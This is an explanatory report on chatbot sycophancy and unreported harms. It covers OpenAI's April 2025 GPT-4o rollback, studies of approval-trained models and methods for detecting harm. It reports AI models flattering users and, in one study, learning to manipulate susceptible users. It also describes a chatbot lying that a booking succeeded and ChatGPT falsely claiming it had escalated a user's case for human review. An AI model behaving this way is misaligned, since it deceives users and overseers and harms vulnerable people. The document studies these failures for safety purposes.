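In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI had trained it partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users who tried it before launch seemed to like it. A thumbs-up for a harmful answer is worse than no feedback, which teaches a scorer nothing, because it trains the scorer to rate that answer above a harmless one.

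### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, at the end of April. OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, which made the model "overly supportive but disingenuous". The programmer Simon Willison (2025) called this post "relatively thin". On 2 May, OpenAI published a much fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which Willison compared to a good report on a service outage.

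Like Meta, OpenAI trains its chatbot with several weighted reward signals, for whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update combined changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including fresher data, better use of what ChatGPT remembers about a user, and an additional reward signal based on thumbs ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

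A small change in how the reward signals are weighted can be enough to make training favour flattery. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer 0.70 and a flattering one 0.60, while the thumbs signal scores them 0.50 and 0.80. If the thumbs signal counts for 20% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, 0.66 to 0.64. At 30%, the flattering answer scores higher by the same margin, and every round of training then pushes the model towards flattery.

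OpenAI's tests before the launch generally looked good, but none of them measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, and also covered high-stakes questions on topics such as suicide. OpenAI also gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences and usage with those for the old one. These users seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model was "slightly off", though several were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI chose to go with the users' approval over the testers' impressions and launched the model.

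The trial with users was unlikely to reveal the problem because it measured success partly by the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that training had used as a reward. The scorer for Disqus comments had a similar weakness because its developers tested it mainly against more user reports.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, it had concluded from early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. Meanwhile, users had complained publicly. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats an example from Bloomberg in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger, and ChatGPT replied, "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew."

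User feedback probably contributed to the update's sycophancy, but it also helped OpenAI detect it. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before each launch, and to block a launch over it even if trial users approve.

### How much the thumbs were to blame

OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and says only that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. Neither post gives the weights of the reward signals or results for a version trained without the new signal. In the first post, OpenAI also says it was already using thumbs ratings to teach its models, so the update increased or changed their influence rather than introducing them.

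Outside commentators have tended to describe a more general mechanism. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* defines sycophancy as the pursuit of human approval, often by exploiting quirks in the people who evaluate a model's answers. This definition fits OpenAI's account but is not separate evidence about the update. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) argues that training for immediate satisfaction has probably already made models more likely to appease users, though the study did not examine any company's training.

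In a preprint of their study, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report sycophancy in 11 models from seven developers, including a version of GPT-4o from November 2024, so the April update cannot be the whole explanation. The thumbs signal may have made an existing tendency worse.

### Why approval is worse than silence

Suppose a company scores an answer's harm by the share of its ratings that are thumbs-down. As with mistaken reports, this ranks answers correctly only if harmful answers have a larger thumbs-down share than harmless ones. The table shows three invented cases for advice about medicines.

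| How users react to dangerous advice | Thumbs-down share, dangerous advice | Thumbs-down share, sound advice | Resulting order |
|---|---|---|---|
| They recognise the danger | 60% | 20% | Dangerous advice scores as riskier |
| They cannot tell the difference | 20% | 20% | No order |
| They like it better | 5% | 20% | Dangerous advice scores as safer |

If the scorer can tell the two kinds of advice apart, its AUC for them is 1 in the first case, 0.5 in the second and 0 in the third. An AUC of 0 means it ranks every dangerous answer below every sound one, and more ratings would only reinforce this order. In the earlier example of 100,000 answers, the dangerous medical advice still ranked above the 96,000 ordinary answers, even though users hardly ever reported it. If users had approved of the advice, it would have ranked below them.

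The difference matters even more in training. If users cannot tell dangerous advice from sound advice, their ratings don't reward the chatbot for giving more dangerous advice, but if they prefer the dangerous advice, the chatbot gets a higher reward each time it gives that instead of sound advice.

### How people rate answers that take their side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues measured how often chatbots side with the user, using 3,027 general requests for advice, 2,000 Reddit posts about personal conflicts and 6,560 statements describing potentially harmful actions. The Reddit posts came from a forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, and the researchers chose posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong.

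They report that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, which appears to mean 49 percentage points. On the general requests, human advisers endorsed the person's action 39% of the time, and the models' rate was 48 points higher. On the Reddit posts, the models sided with the author 51% of the time, while the community never did. The models also endorsed 47% of the harmful actions.

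The 51% is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model choosing its verdicts at random would have scored 50%. The other two rates exclude the majority of answers, which took no clear position. The typical model gave about 900 usable answers to the 3,027 general requests. Cheng and colleagues found the same pattern when they counted the unclear answers in other ways.

The experiments on people bear more directly on ratings. In two of them, 1,605 Americans imagined themselves in one of four conflicts in which Reddit users had judged the person to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In another, 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it with GPT-4o over eight turns. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a version instructed to treat their actions as justified or to one instructed to treat them as unjustified.

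| Supportive compared with critical replies | Imagined conflicts | Real conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in having been right | 43% and 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | 21% and 28% lower | 10% lower |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the conflict. In these messages, 75% of those who had received critical replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received supportive ones. Telling people that the reply came from an AI model rather than a human made them trust it less but did not reduce its effect on their judgement.

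People nevertheless rated the quality of the supportive replies 9% to 15% higher. They trusted the supportive chatbot more, and rated their likelihood of using it again 13% higher. Some praised it as objective or fair. All participants had to give a rating, so correcting for missing feedback would not have removed this preference.

The comparison probably exaggerates the effect of ordinary sycophancy, because the critical chatbot had instructions to call people's behaviour morally unacceptable. An answer that set out both sides might have earned better ratings than either chatbot. In the real conflicts, nobody knows who was at fault, so some participants may have been right to feel more confident. Participants also gave their ratings immediately after one conversation, too early to account for later harms such as losing a friend over a missing apology.

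### A chatbot that learned whom to manipulate

Repeated training on approval can produce much worse behaviour than flattery. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) trained a small Llama 3 chatbot that had already had safety training. In each round, the chatbot talked to simulated users, played by other language models, which rated the conversations. The researchers then updated the chatbot, using the best-rated conversations as good examples and the worst-rated as bad ones. This method needs only single ratings, such as a thumbs up or down, rather than comparisons of two answers to the same prompt.

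| Situation | What earned good ratings | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| A user is tempted by drugs, violence or theft | Support for the urge | Encourage it |
| A booking tool fails, and the user cannot see this | Not mentioning the failure | Claim that the booking succeeded, or discourage the user from booking |
| A user hesitates over a risky step | The user taking the step and enjoying it | Leave out the dangers |
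| A user asks a political question | Agreement | Endorse extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one conversation, the trained chatbot told a simulated transplant patient that missing a dose of the drug that prevents organ rejection was unlikely to make a huge difference. The patient skipped the dose and told the chatbot that doing so had felt amazing.

Few real users would want a chatbot to encourage their drug use, so Williams and colleagues repeated the first experiment with only 2% of the simulated users rewarding such encouragement. The chatbot learned to encourage those users and to behave well with everyone else. It recognised them from notes about the user, like those a chatbot's memory might contain. In two nearly identical conversations, a chef had shouted at a colleague and snapped at his wife. The chatbot suggested looking for the causes of his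 anger when the notes described him as independent, but blamed his staff and family for being weak when the notes described him as gullible.

The notes made susceptible users unusually easy to identify. In further experiments, where half of the users rewarded harmful answers, the chatbot could also learn from subtler cues, though sometimes with slightly more difficulty.

Williams and colleagues tried to prevent this by adding two public collections of safety examples to the training data. Even when these made up 75% of the data, they did little to reduce the harmful behaviour towards users who rewarded it. The examples did improve the chatbot's results on standard tests. Its score on a test of toxic language fell from 0.12 before this training to 0.04, although it was still encouraging harmful urges. The safety examples may have had little effect on this behaviour because they came from other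 kinds of conversation, so the chatbot could learn to behave well in those and still earn rewards for harmful behaviour from these users.

Another remedy was to have a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often helped more, but not always. In the booking experiment, the chatbot stopped telling the obvious lie that a booking had succeeded, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead. When the tool failed for a user who wanted a film festival pass, the chatbot gave what looked like ordinary advice, warning that reading subtitles could be tiring and suggesting a shorter film first.

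Williams and colleagues instructed their simulated users to reward harm, so the study cannot show how many real people would. It shows what training can do with such approval if it exists. The evidence from real users is milder so far, since Meta's chatbots trained on heart reactions mostly became warmer and said goodbye too soon. But a company might not notice harm to a few targeted users in its average results. A chatbot that harmed only the susceptible 2% would behave normally in 98% of conversations, and in nearly all tests that use prompts without a user's history. When Williams and colleagues trained a chatbot with users of whom 2% were susceptible, its scores on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity were almost the same as before training.

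### What clinicians preferred

Experts should be less likely than patients to approve of bad medical advice. Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Preferred, Not Safer* with more than 736 clinicians from over 28 countries. The clinicians made 26,804 comparisons between answers from 13 language models, without knowing which model wrote each answer. They also scored answers from −2 to +2 on several criteria, including harmlessness and accuracy. A score of −1 or lower meant the answer was unsafe, misleading or otherwise unacceptable.

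The model that clinicians preferred most, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, failed on harmlessness in 18.0% of ratings, the highest rate of any model with published results. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Elhassan and colleagues describe as more conservative, was a close second in preference and failed in 7.2%. DeepSeek-Chat, ranked third, had the lowest failure rate at 5.0%. Across the 12 models with published results, the correlation between preference score and failure rate is about −0.06, so preference barely predicted which models were safer. The paper reports a much stronger correlation of −0.61 between preference rank and failure rate, which does not match these figures.

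The models also answered different questions. For example, models that could read images more often received difficult cases, such as heart traces, so neither comparison shows which model is safest.

Clinicians' individual choices are more reassuring. Elhassan and colleagues examined 5,168 comparisons in which the same clinician had scored both answers. The preferred answer was safer in 54.0% of cases, equally safe in 42.0%, and less safe in 4.0%. When clinicians saw a difference in safety, they chose the safer answer 93% of the time.

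The ties help explain how a popular model can fail so often. If two answers are equally safe, the clearer or more complete one should win. If they are equally dangerous, one still has to win, and its model moves up the ranking. Length, clarity and completeness together predicted the clinicians' choices slightly better than accuracy and harmlessness did. A scorer trained on these choices would learn a mixture of safety and presentation, and it could not distinguish a good answer from the better of two bad ones.

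This is close to the best case for learning from preferences, because clinicians can recognise much of what is wrong with a medical answer. A patient judging the same pair would rely more on how clear and confident each answer sounded. Even the clinicians' scores cover only the dangers they noticed, because the same clinician gave both the preference and the safety judgement.

### Allan Brooks's three weeks

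Some users recognise a harm only after weeks of apparent satisfaction. Allan Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner with no history of mental illness, came to believe in May 2025 that he had discovered a powerful new kind of mathematics and that the fate of the world depended on him. ChatGPT encouraged him through a conversation of more than a million words and 300 hours (Nolan, 2025, *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*). He broke free after about three weeks, with help from Google's chatbot Gemini, and felt deeply betrayed. OpenAI had already withdrawn the April update by then, so restoring the earlier version of GPT-4o had not removed the danger.

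Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, studied the whole conversation with Brooks's permission. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025) found that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages to Brooks. He told Nolan that OpenAI had classifiers that could detect ChatGPT over-validating Brooks, but that their signal "was disconnected from the rest of the safety loop". This suggests that a scorer with a definition of over-validation could find the harm while the user was still enthusiastic, though it does not mean that anyone at OpenAI saw a warning at the time.

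Ratings and usage would have made this conversation look like a success. A person who spends 300 hours with a chatbot looks like a very satisfied customer, and usage patterns were among the things OpenAI measured in its trials with users. If a company trained a scorer on each week's feedback at the end of that week, it would record three weeks of conversations like this one as successes before receiving the first complaint. It would then have to trace the complaint to the messages that caused the trouble, and no single message may look bad enough to explain it.

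When Brooks realised what had happened, he told ChatGPT that OpenAI needed to know. ChatGPT replied that it would "escalate this conversation internally". A few hours later it told him that it had submitted several critical flags and that the conversation was awaiting human review as a "high-severity incident". None of this was true. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT cannot start a human review, and ChatGPT also cannot see whether automatic systems have flagged a conversation.

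A false confirmation like this can lower the reporting rate further. Brooks had noticed the harm, objected to it and tried to report it, but a more trusting user would have believed the confirmation and stopped there. Brooks went on to write to OpenAI's support team, offering transcripts and describing a severe psychological impact. Adler found that the first personal reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT used for Brooks. After Brooks protested, another message advised him to give problematic answers a thumbs-down. He wrote again with excerpts and still saw no sign that anyone had read his reports.

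OpenAI told Nolan that the conversations involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since improved responses to people in distress. Nolan also mentions an estimate of at least 17 reported cases of people falling into delusions after long conversations with chatbots. Stanford HAI's *AI's delusional spirals and what to do about them* describes a common pattern in which someone presents a grandiose or paranoid idea and the chatbot endlessly encourages it without pushing back. Reported cases cannot show how often this happens, because they include only people who recovered enough to complain and people whose delusions were discovered by family or researchers.

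After the April update, OpenAI planned to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. That could help in cases like Brooks's, where the user ends up feeling betrayed. It would help less with the people in the experiments on personal conflicts. Someone who never apologises to a friend may never find out that an apology would have saved the friendship, and may stay satisfied with the chatbot for years.

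### Users who noticed

Many people do recognise sycophancy and dislike it. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, on OpenAI's forum, a user responded to the company's first explanation by complaining of "absurd, unearned praise" and calling it manipulation. Without such complaints, OpenAI might have taken longer than a weekend to reconsider. A company could also use them to write a standard for trained raters to apply when judging new answers.

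Public complaints cannot show what share of users noticed the flattery. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users then. If one in 10,000 had complained publicly, there would have been 50,000 complaints, enough for widespread news coverage and several research datasets, but we would still not know what the other 99.99% thought. Complaints collected from Reddit have the same limitation, because people who did not notice the flattery, or who enjoyed it, have little reason to post about it.

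Some flattery is also easier to notice than other flattery. A user who laughs at being called a genius may still believe a chatbot that takes their side in a quarrel. The April update was easy to notice partly because it changed the tone of every conversation at once, so users could compare it with the previous week. They could not make that comparison if a chatbot had always been somewhat too agreeable.

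Other users notice the flattery and approve of it. In *I thought AI's constant praise was annoying*, the journalist Becca Caddy (2026) disliked the praise and then met people who loved it. One of them found it sycophantic but enjoyed the "dopamine hits". A thumbs-up from such a person accurately reflects what they want, and they would learn nothing new from a warning that the chatbot is flattering them.

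Other users may approve only because they don't see the whole pattern. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) studied people who treat chatbots as all-knowing authorities on personal questions, such as whether to leave a job or a partner. They analysed 140,000 prompts donated by 52 people and showed the donors how they had been using chatbots. The donors often hadn't realised how much they relied on chatbots in this way, and said they were dissatisfied once they saw the analysis. Ratings of individual answers would not have shown this dissatisfaction. However, 52 people willing to share their chat histories are not typical users, and being unhappy with one's own habits is different from judging an answer harmful.

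## Looking for chatbot harms that nobody reported

When users like a harmful answer, or say nothing about it, the company has to find it without their help. Chatbots hold too many conversations for people to read, so companies have started using AI models to choose which ones to examine closely. OpenAI has searched for conversations in which the user's mood got worse. Other researchers look for warning signs in the chatbot's answers or collect complaints from outside the company. Each of these methods misses some harms. The most direct way to estimate how many is to have experts read a random sample of the answers that nobody reported.

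### Conversations that turn sour

*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) explains how OpenAI's search works. Language models acting as judges go through past ChatGPT conversations and pick out those in which the user's mood deteriorated, whether or not the user complained. One example would be a conversation in which someone asks for advice about a difficult situation and grows steadily more discouraged. The judges then assess whether ChatGPT did anything wrong that might have caused the change, and quote their evidence. They are not told in advance which faults to look for. Finally, AI models group similar diagnoses to reveal recurring faults.

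OpenAI uses users' mood only to choose conversations for inspection and does not train ChatGPT to improve their mood. Training a chatbot to keep people cheerful would make it more likely to flatter them.

Some of the faults were obvious to users. ChatGPT told one person it was working on a task in the background, kept them waiting for hours and then said it couldn't do the work. Another person had felt a strong earthquake, but ChatGPT repeatedly said there was no evidence of one in the area. Sheahan reports that the judges also found faults that users did not seem to notice.

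Conversations with a worsening mood were about twice as likely to contain a violation of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. Mood is therefore a useful guide to where to look, but a search based on it could still miss most violations. For example, if mood worsened in 5,000 of 100,000 conversations, and 2% of those contained a violation compared with 1% of the rest, there would be 100 conversations with violations among the 5,000 and 950 among the other 95,000. Even perfect judges would find fewer than a tenth of the violating conversations if they checked only the 5,000. Sheahan does not give the real shares. The Model Spec also covers minor faults such as repetitive text, so the doubling may not hold for serious harm.

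To test the judges, OpenAI combined real conversations with others in which people deliberately tried to make the chatbot misbehave. The judges rated each fault from 0 (none) to 7 (most severe), and Sheahan compared their ratings with those of human experts. More capable judges came closer to the experts. GPT-5 did better than the older model o3, which did better than o1, and letting a judge reason for longer helped a little. The better judges also found more of the real faults without raising too many false alarms. But faults were more common in this test than in ordinary use, so a larger share of the judges' flags would be false alarms in ordinary use.

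A search that starts from users' reactions also cannot find faults that users don't react to. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 classify 100,000 English conversations from WildChat. It found some kind of failure in 63% of them, and in 79% of those failures the user gave no overt sign of a problem. Most of these were quality failures, such as a plausible answer to a question other than the one the user meant, rather than harms.

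The share of failures that were invisible was 79% partly because in 63% of the conversations the user sent only one message, and so never had a chance to object. When Potts and Sudhof looked only at longer conversations, the share fell to 50%. They also gave 2,000 of the single-message prompts to four newer models, which failed much less often, though most of their failures were again invisible. No user replied to the new answers, so this part of the study doesn't show how people react to today's chatbots. OpenAI's judges can detect subtle changes of tone, so they might find some of the failures that Potts and Sudhof call invisible.

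### Errors that AI judges miss

AI judges could ignore the user's mood and look directly for bad answers. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that such judges would miss errors that users can point out. They took good answers to 500 difficult questions, mostly about programming and mathematics, and had an AI model plant one error in each. One type of error was a missing detail, which could make a database command delete every account instead of only the inactive ones. They also collected 1,000 real conversations in which users had criticised an answer.

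Two models, Gemini 3 Flash and the smaller Qwen3-8B, then tried to improve each answer, once with the user's feedback and once without. For the planted errors, the feedback was simulated and explained how to fix the problem. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, checked whether each revision fixed the problem. In a separate test, the same model chose the better of the two revisions without seeing the feedback. The last column of the table covers only cases where the revision made with feedback fixed the problem and the other did not.

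| Model and type of error | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback | Judge chose the fixed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, planted | 86.3% | 95.6% | 54.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, planted | 42.7% | 77.9% | 80.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, real | 70% | 89% | 34% |
| Qwen3-8B, real | 26% | 53% | 54% |

The judge could detect the planted errors when it compared an original answer with the damaged copy, choosing the original at least 96% of the time. It had much more trouble comparing two revised answers that differed in many ways, and tended to favour improvements in style. It did worst on errors that Gemini 3 Flash couldn't fix alone, which suggests that models have trouble detecting the errors they can't correct. This matters for any company that uses a chatbot to check its own answers or those of a similar model.

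Even feedback that only marked the answer as wrong helped. In a smaller test, it raised the share of fixed answers from 86.3% to 89.7% for the larger model and from 49.2% to 59.5% for the smaller one. So a company can learn something from a thumbs-down without an explanation that its AI models would have overlooked.

The results for real conversations are less certain. The model and a human annotator agreed only slightly more often than chance on whether an answer had fixed the problem (a kappa of 0.24, where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement). For planted errors, the kappa was 0.81. The study also tested correctness more than harm.

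Users sometimes know things that no judge could work out from the answer alone. One person in OpenAI's study asked for an Excel macro to delete certain data, but didn't specify whether to clear cells or remove whole rows. ChatGPT's macro removed whole rows, and the user discovered the fault only after running it and losing all their data. By contrast, a judge with knowledge of pharmacology can recognise dangerous advice about warfarin even if the patient says thanks. Neither user reports nor a judge would identify an answer that is dangerous only because of an illness the user never mentioned, unless the user later became ill and said so.

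AI judges also recognise some harms less reliably than others. *AICompanionBench* (Ren, Ebrahimi and Ma, 2026) tested 20 models on 2,123 conversations with the companion chatbot Replika that users had posted on Reddit. The models sorted each conversation into one of eight kinds of harm or "no harm". Their accuracy ranged from 26% to 86%, and even strong models had trouble recognising manipulation and often flagged harmless conversations. The human annotator saw the models' answers before settling on the final labels, which may have made the models look more accurate than they were.

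### Harm to people outside the conversation

OpenAI's search found some harm to third parties, but mostly by luck. One user asked ChatGPT to rewrite a message begging another person for a gift card. Such requests to an intimate contact are common in romance scams. ChatGPT had earlier cautioned against asking for money, but it wrote a polished appeal anyway. Sheahan calls the discovery "a fortunate catch". The judges noticed the conversation because the pleas mentioned the writer's distress, and the judges took this as a sign that the user might be upset. If the user was a scammer, the distress may have been faked.

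Another user was interested in a girl and wanted to make her cry, and ChatGPT suggested increasingly forceful tactics. The search found the conversation because the user became anxious about whether she would reply. But ChatGPT had broken a rule against negativity towards individuals, which protects the girl rather than the user. If the user had been calm and pleased with the advice, the search would probably have missed the conversation, although the girl might have suffered just as much.

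People in her position can rarely report the chatbot, because they don't know it helped write the message. A survey like Instagram's could measure how many people receive cruel or fraudulent messages, but the recipients could not say which ones came from a chatbot.

Anthropic has a method for detecting misuse that does not depend on a user being upset. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes adding a short instruction after each of Claude's responses. Claude then reports whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm, whether it refused, and how urgently a person should review the conversation. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the method caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger AI classifier labeled potentially harmful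 and 94% of those it labeled high-priority. Anthropic has also used it to find large-scale misuse that its other methods had missed.

These percentages measure agreement with another AI system, so they do not account for misuse that both missed. False alarms would also outnumber correct ones if misuse were rare. If 100 out of a million conversations involved misuse, Claude would flag 78 of them along with about 10,000 harmless ones, so reviewers would depend heavily on the urgency scores. Because the method looks for harmful requests, it may also miss harmful answers to innocent questions, such as wrongly telling a patient that ibuprofen is safe to take with warfarin.

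### Public posts, pooled reports and risk factors

A company can also learn about harms from people who never press its report button. Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Move Fast and Mend Things*, used an AI model to search 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026. The model selected 575,000 posts about harms from AI, which the researchers sorted into 12 categories. The posts showed growing concern about AI agents that breach people's privacy, and grief among users whose AI companions had been discontinued. Posts can also describe harm to people who did not use the AI system, such as someone whose data a company used without permission.

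Reddit users are more likely than the general population to be young, male, American and highly educated, and people can complain about AI only if they know it was involved. Rowe and colleagues left out comments and posts shorter than 50 words. They included fears as well as harms that had already happened, so the number of posts is not a count of harms.

Their check of the AI model makes it easy to underestimate how many relevant posts it missed. They read 50 posts the model had selected and 50 it had rejected. The reported accuracy figures imply that 15 of the selected posts were irrelevant and one of the rejected posts was relevant, so the model found 35 of the 36 relevant posts in this sample, or 97%. But in the full collection, it rejected about nine posts for each one it selected. If one in 50 of the rejected posts was relevant, the model missed about 100,000 relevant posts and found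 only about 80% of the total. One missed post is very weak evidence, so the true percentage could be much higher or lower.

Dai and colleagues point out that public complaints favour problems that make popular posts. Users could easily produce funny or shocking examples of sycophancy after the April 2025 update, but an error that affects a few patients is less likely to spread. Dai and colleagues propose pooling individual reports about a particular AI system and acting when a pattern emerges. The company that makes the system could run the scheme, as could an outside body or an organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital. A charity might collect reports from people refused loans by a bank's algorithm and check whether it refused some groups unusually often. Those applicants could report the refusal even though they never used the algorithm themselves. According to Dai and colleagues,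 no public scheme of this kind is in mainstream use for AI systems.

The third approach does not require anyone to complain. Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, built detectors at Microsoft for eight kinds of chatbot behaviour that might contribute to psychological harm. These include claiming to have emotions, asking the user to stay for the chatbot's sake, presenting itself as better than human relationships and promising always to agree with the user. The detectors assess the chatbot's answers, so they are as likely to flag a happy user's conversation as an unhappy user's.

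A simple classifier first picks out suspicious answers, and an AI judge then checks them. On answers labelled by a person, 86% of the flags were correct and the system found 76% of the behaviours, averaged over the eight kinds. On WildChat, the classifier cut the number of answers the judge had to check by about 97%.

One affectionate sentence may do no harm, so Akpinar and colleagues recommend looking for repeated flags. They studied conversations between chatbots and people with signs of delusional thinking. Once a behaviour had appeared, it was about 4 to 7 times as likely as usual to appear in the chatbot's next answer. Tracking repetition might help in cases like that of Allan Brooks, where no single message needed to look alarming. But the detectors find only the behaviours on their list, which does not include dangerous medical advice. One listed behaviour concerns third parties, helping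 a user to spy on someone, but it appeared too rarely in those conversations to analyse.

| Source | Harms it can reveal | Who or what it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Public posts | Harms to users and to other people who know that AI was involved | People who do not post, and harms they have not noticed |
| Pooled reports | Less dramatic problems that form a pattern across many reports | People who do not know about the scheme or do not realise that they were harmed |
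| Risk-factor detectors | Risky behaviour that users like | Behaviour not on the list, and most harm to third parties |

None of these sources shows how common harm is. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, explain that a count of incidents depends on how much people use AI, how often it harms them and how readily people report the harm. In a database of news reports, they counted 2 cases for 2024 in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. Most of the increase came from a few entries that each described many people, including one based on OpenAI's statement about its users.

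### What happens when people do report

Even people who recognise a harm and report it may hear nothing back. In CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, researchers set up a ChatGPT account in September 2025 for an imaginary 13-year-old girl in Dublin. They got harmful answers about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders, sometimes by claiming to be preparing a presentation. They then reported the 20 worst answers through OpenAI's form for users in the European Union. OpenAI replied once in the next two weeks, and that reply did not identify the report it was about, address the harmful content or explain what the girl could do next.

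OpenAI staff may have read the other 19 reports without replying, so the test does not show that the company ignored them. The test also involved only one account, which sent all its reports on the same day. But a real user could not tell whether anyone had read their reports, and getting no reply discourages some people from reporting again.

Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, has examined reporting on four companion chatbots, which offer friendship or romance. Its *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps* gives the worldwide number of reports between July and September 2025 that each company confirmed as breaches of its rules.

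| Service | Pornography | Child sexual exploitation | Self-harm | Safety staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | 3,164 | 1,527 | 642 | 37 |
| Chai | 504 | 8 | 28 | 6.5 |
| Chub AI | No rule | 47 | No rule | 0 |
| Nomi | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Nomi had only seven employees, none of whom worked solely on safety. A company with few reviewers may confirm few reports, so Nomi's low figures do not show that it was safer. Chub AI had no specific rules on pornography or self-harm, so users could not report breaches of such rules. All 47 of its confirmed reports came from "trusted flaggers", people or organisations with special expertise, rather than from ordinary users.

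None of the four services looked for changes in users' mood. Chai said it had deliberately avoided this because tracking mood works poorly for fiction. A search based on mood would also miss many children, who often don't tell a chatbot how they feel. In 2026, eSafety surveyed 1,950 Australians aged 10 to 17. Of those who had used an AI companion or assistant, 47% said it had made them feel something negative, such as worry, anger or embarrassment. Only 10% of these children told the chatbot how they felt every time or most times, and another 35% told it sometimes.

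Some of this has changed since. Chai has told eSafety about upgrades to its reporting system, Character.AI has told it about a tool to detect negative moods, and Chub AI has withdrawn from Australia. Industry codes that took full effect there in March 2026 require clear ways for users to report problems. Elsewhere, few laws require companies to report harm from AI. As of May 2026, according to Mengesha and colleagues, the EU required reports of serious incidents for some systems, and California required large developers to report catastrophic harms and a few other serious events. Under both rules, companies report to governments, and they can report only the harms they know about.

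### Reading a random sample

Experts can find harms that users missed by labelling a random sample of unreported outputs using a written standard. For common harms, the sample can be small. The invented chatbot described earlier gave a million answers, of which 20,000 were harmful, and received 470 correct reports. Experts who read 1,000 of its unreported answers would find about 20 harmful ones. The company could then estimate that nearly 20,000 harmful answers had gone unreported and that its reporting rate was about 2.3%, close to the true 2.35%. By chance, the experts might easily find 12 or 28 instead, which would give a reporting rate of 3.8% or 1.7%, but either estimate is much closer to the true rate than an unsupported guess of 10%.

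Rare harms take much more reading. If a fraction p of answers is harmful, the chance of finding at least one in a random sample of n answers is

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

When 1 answer in 10,000 is harmful, reading 10,000 answers gives only a 63% chance of finding one. For a 95% chance, the experts have to read about 30,000. At two minutes per answer, that is 1,000 hours of work, and they would find three harmful answers on average. To estimate how common the harm is with a typical error of about 10%, they would need to find 100 harmful answers, which means reading about a million.

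A rare harm can still affect many people. Potts and Sudhof cite a figure of 2.6 billion ChatGPT messages a day in June 2025. If each message received one answer and 1 in 10,000 answers was harmful, there would be 260,000 harmful answers a day.

Experts also make mistakes. If they wrongly labelled 1 in 1,000 harmless answers as harmful, a sample of 30,000 would produce about 30 false alarms and three real harms. A second expert could check those 33 answers in about an hour, but finding a harm the first expert had overlooked would mean rereading the rest of the sample.

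Random audits raise privacy problems too, because someone has to read private conversations. Akpinar and colleagues suggest testing detectors on artificial and public conversations, so that people don't routinely review real ones. OpenAI's mood-based search left out people who had not allowed the company to use their chats to improve its models. An audit with the same restriction would miss harms that mainly affect those people, who may ask the most sensitive questions.

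A company can read much less if it uses a harm scorer to choose most of the sample. OpenAI's LASER is a recent example of this general approach. OpenAI describes it as combining simple classifiers and reasoning models to identify the most valuable data for safety evaluation. The table shows how much reading a good scorer could save in an invented case, where 100 of a million unreported answers are harmful and 80 of those are among the 1% with the highest scores.

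| | All answers | Highest 1% of scores | The rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 990,000 |
| Harmful answers | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Frequency of harm | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 125 | 1 in 49,500 |
| Readings for a 95% chance of finding one | About 30,000 | About 370 | About 148,000 |

If the experts read only high-scoring answers, they can find a harmful one about 80 times faster, but they will never see the other 20 harmful answers, which may be of a different kind. A scorer trained on reports might give high scores to insults and low scores to flattering medical advice. The experts would then find insults, and the scorer would appear to work. When Akpinar and colleagues tried their detectors on outside data, they had people check only the flagged answers, and they acknowledge that this cannot show how many risky answers the detectors missed.

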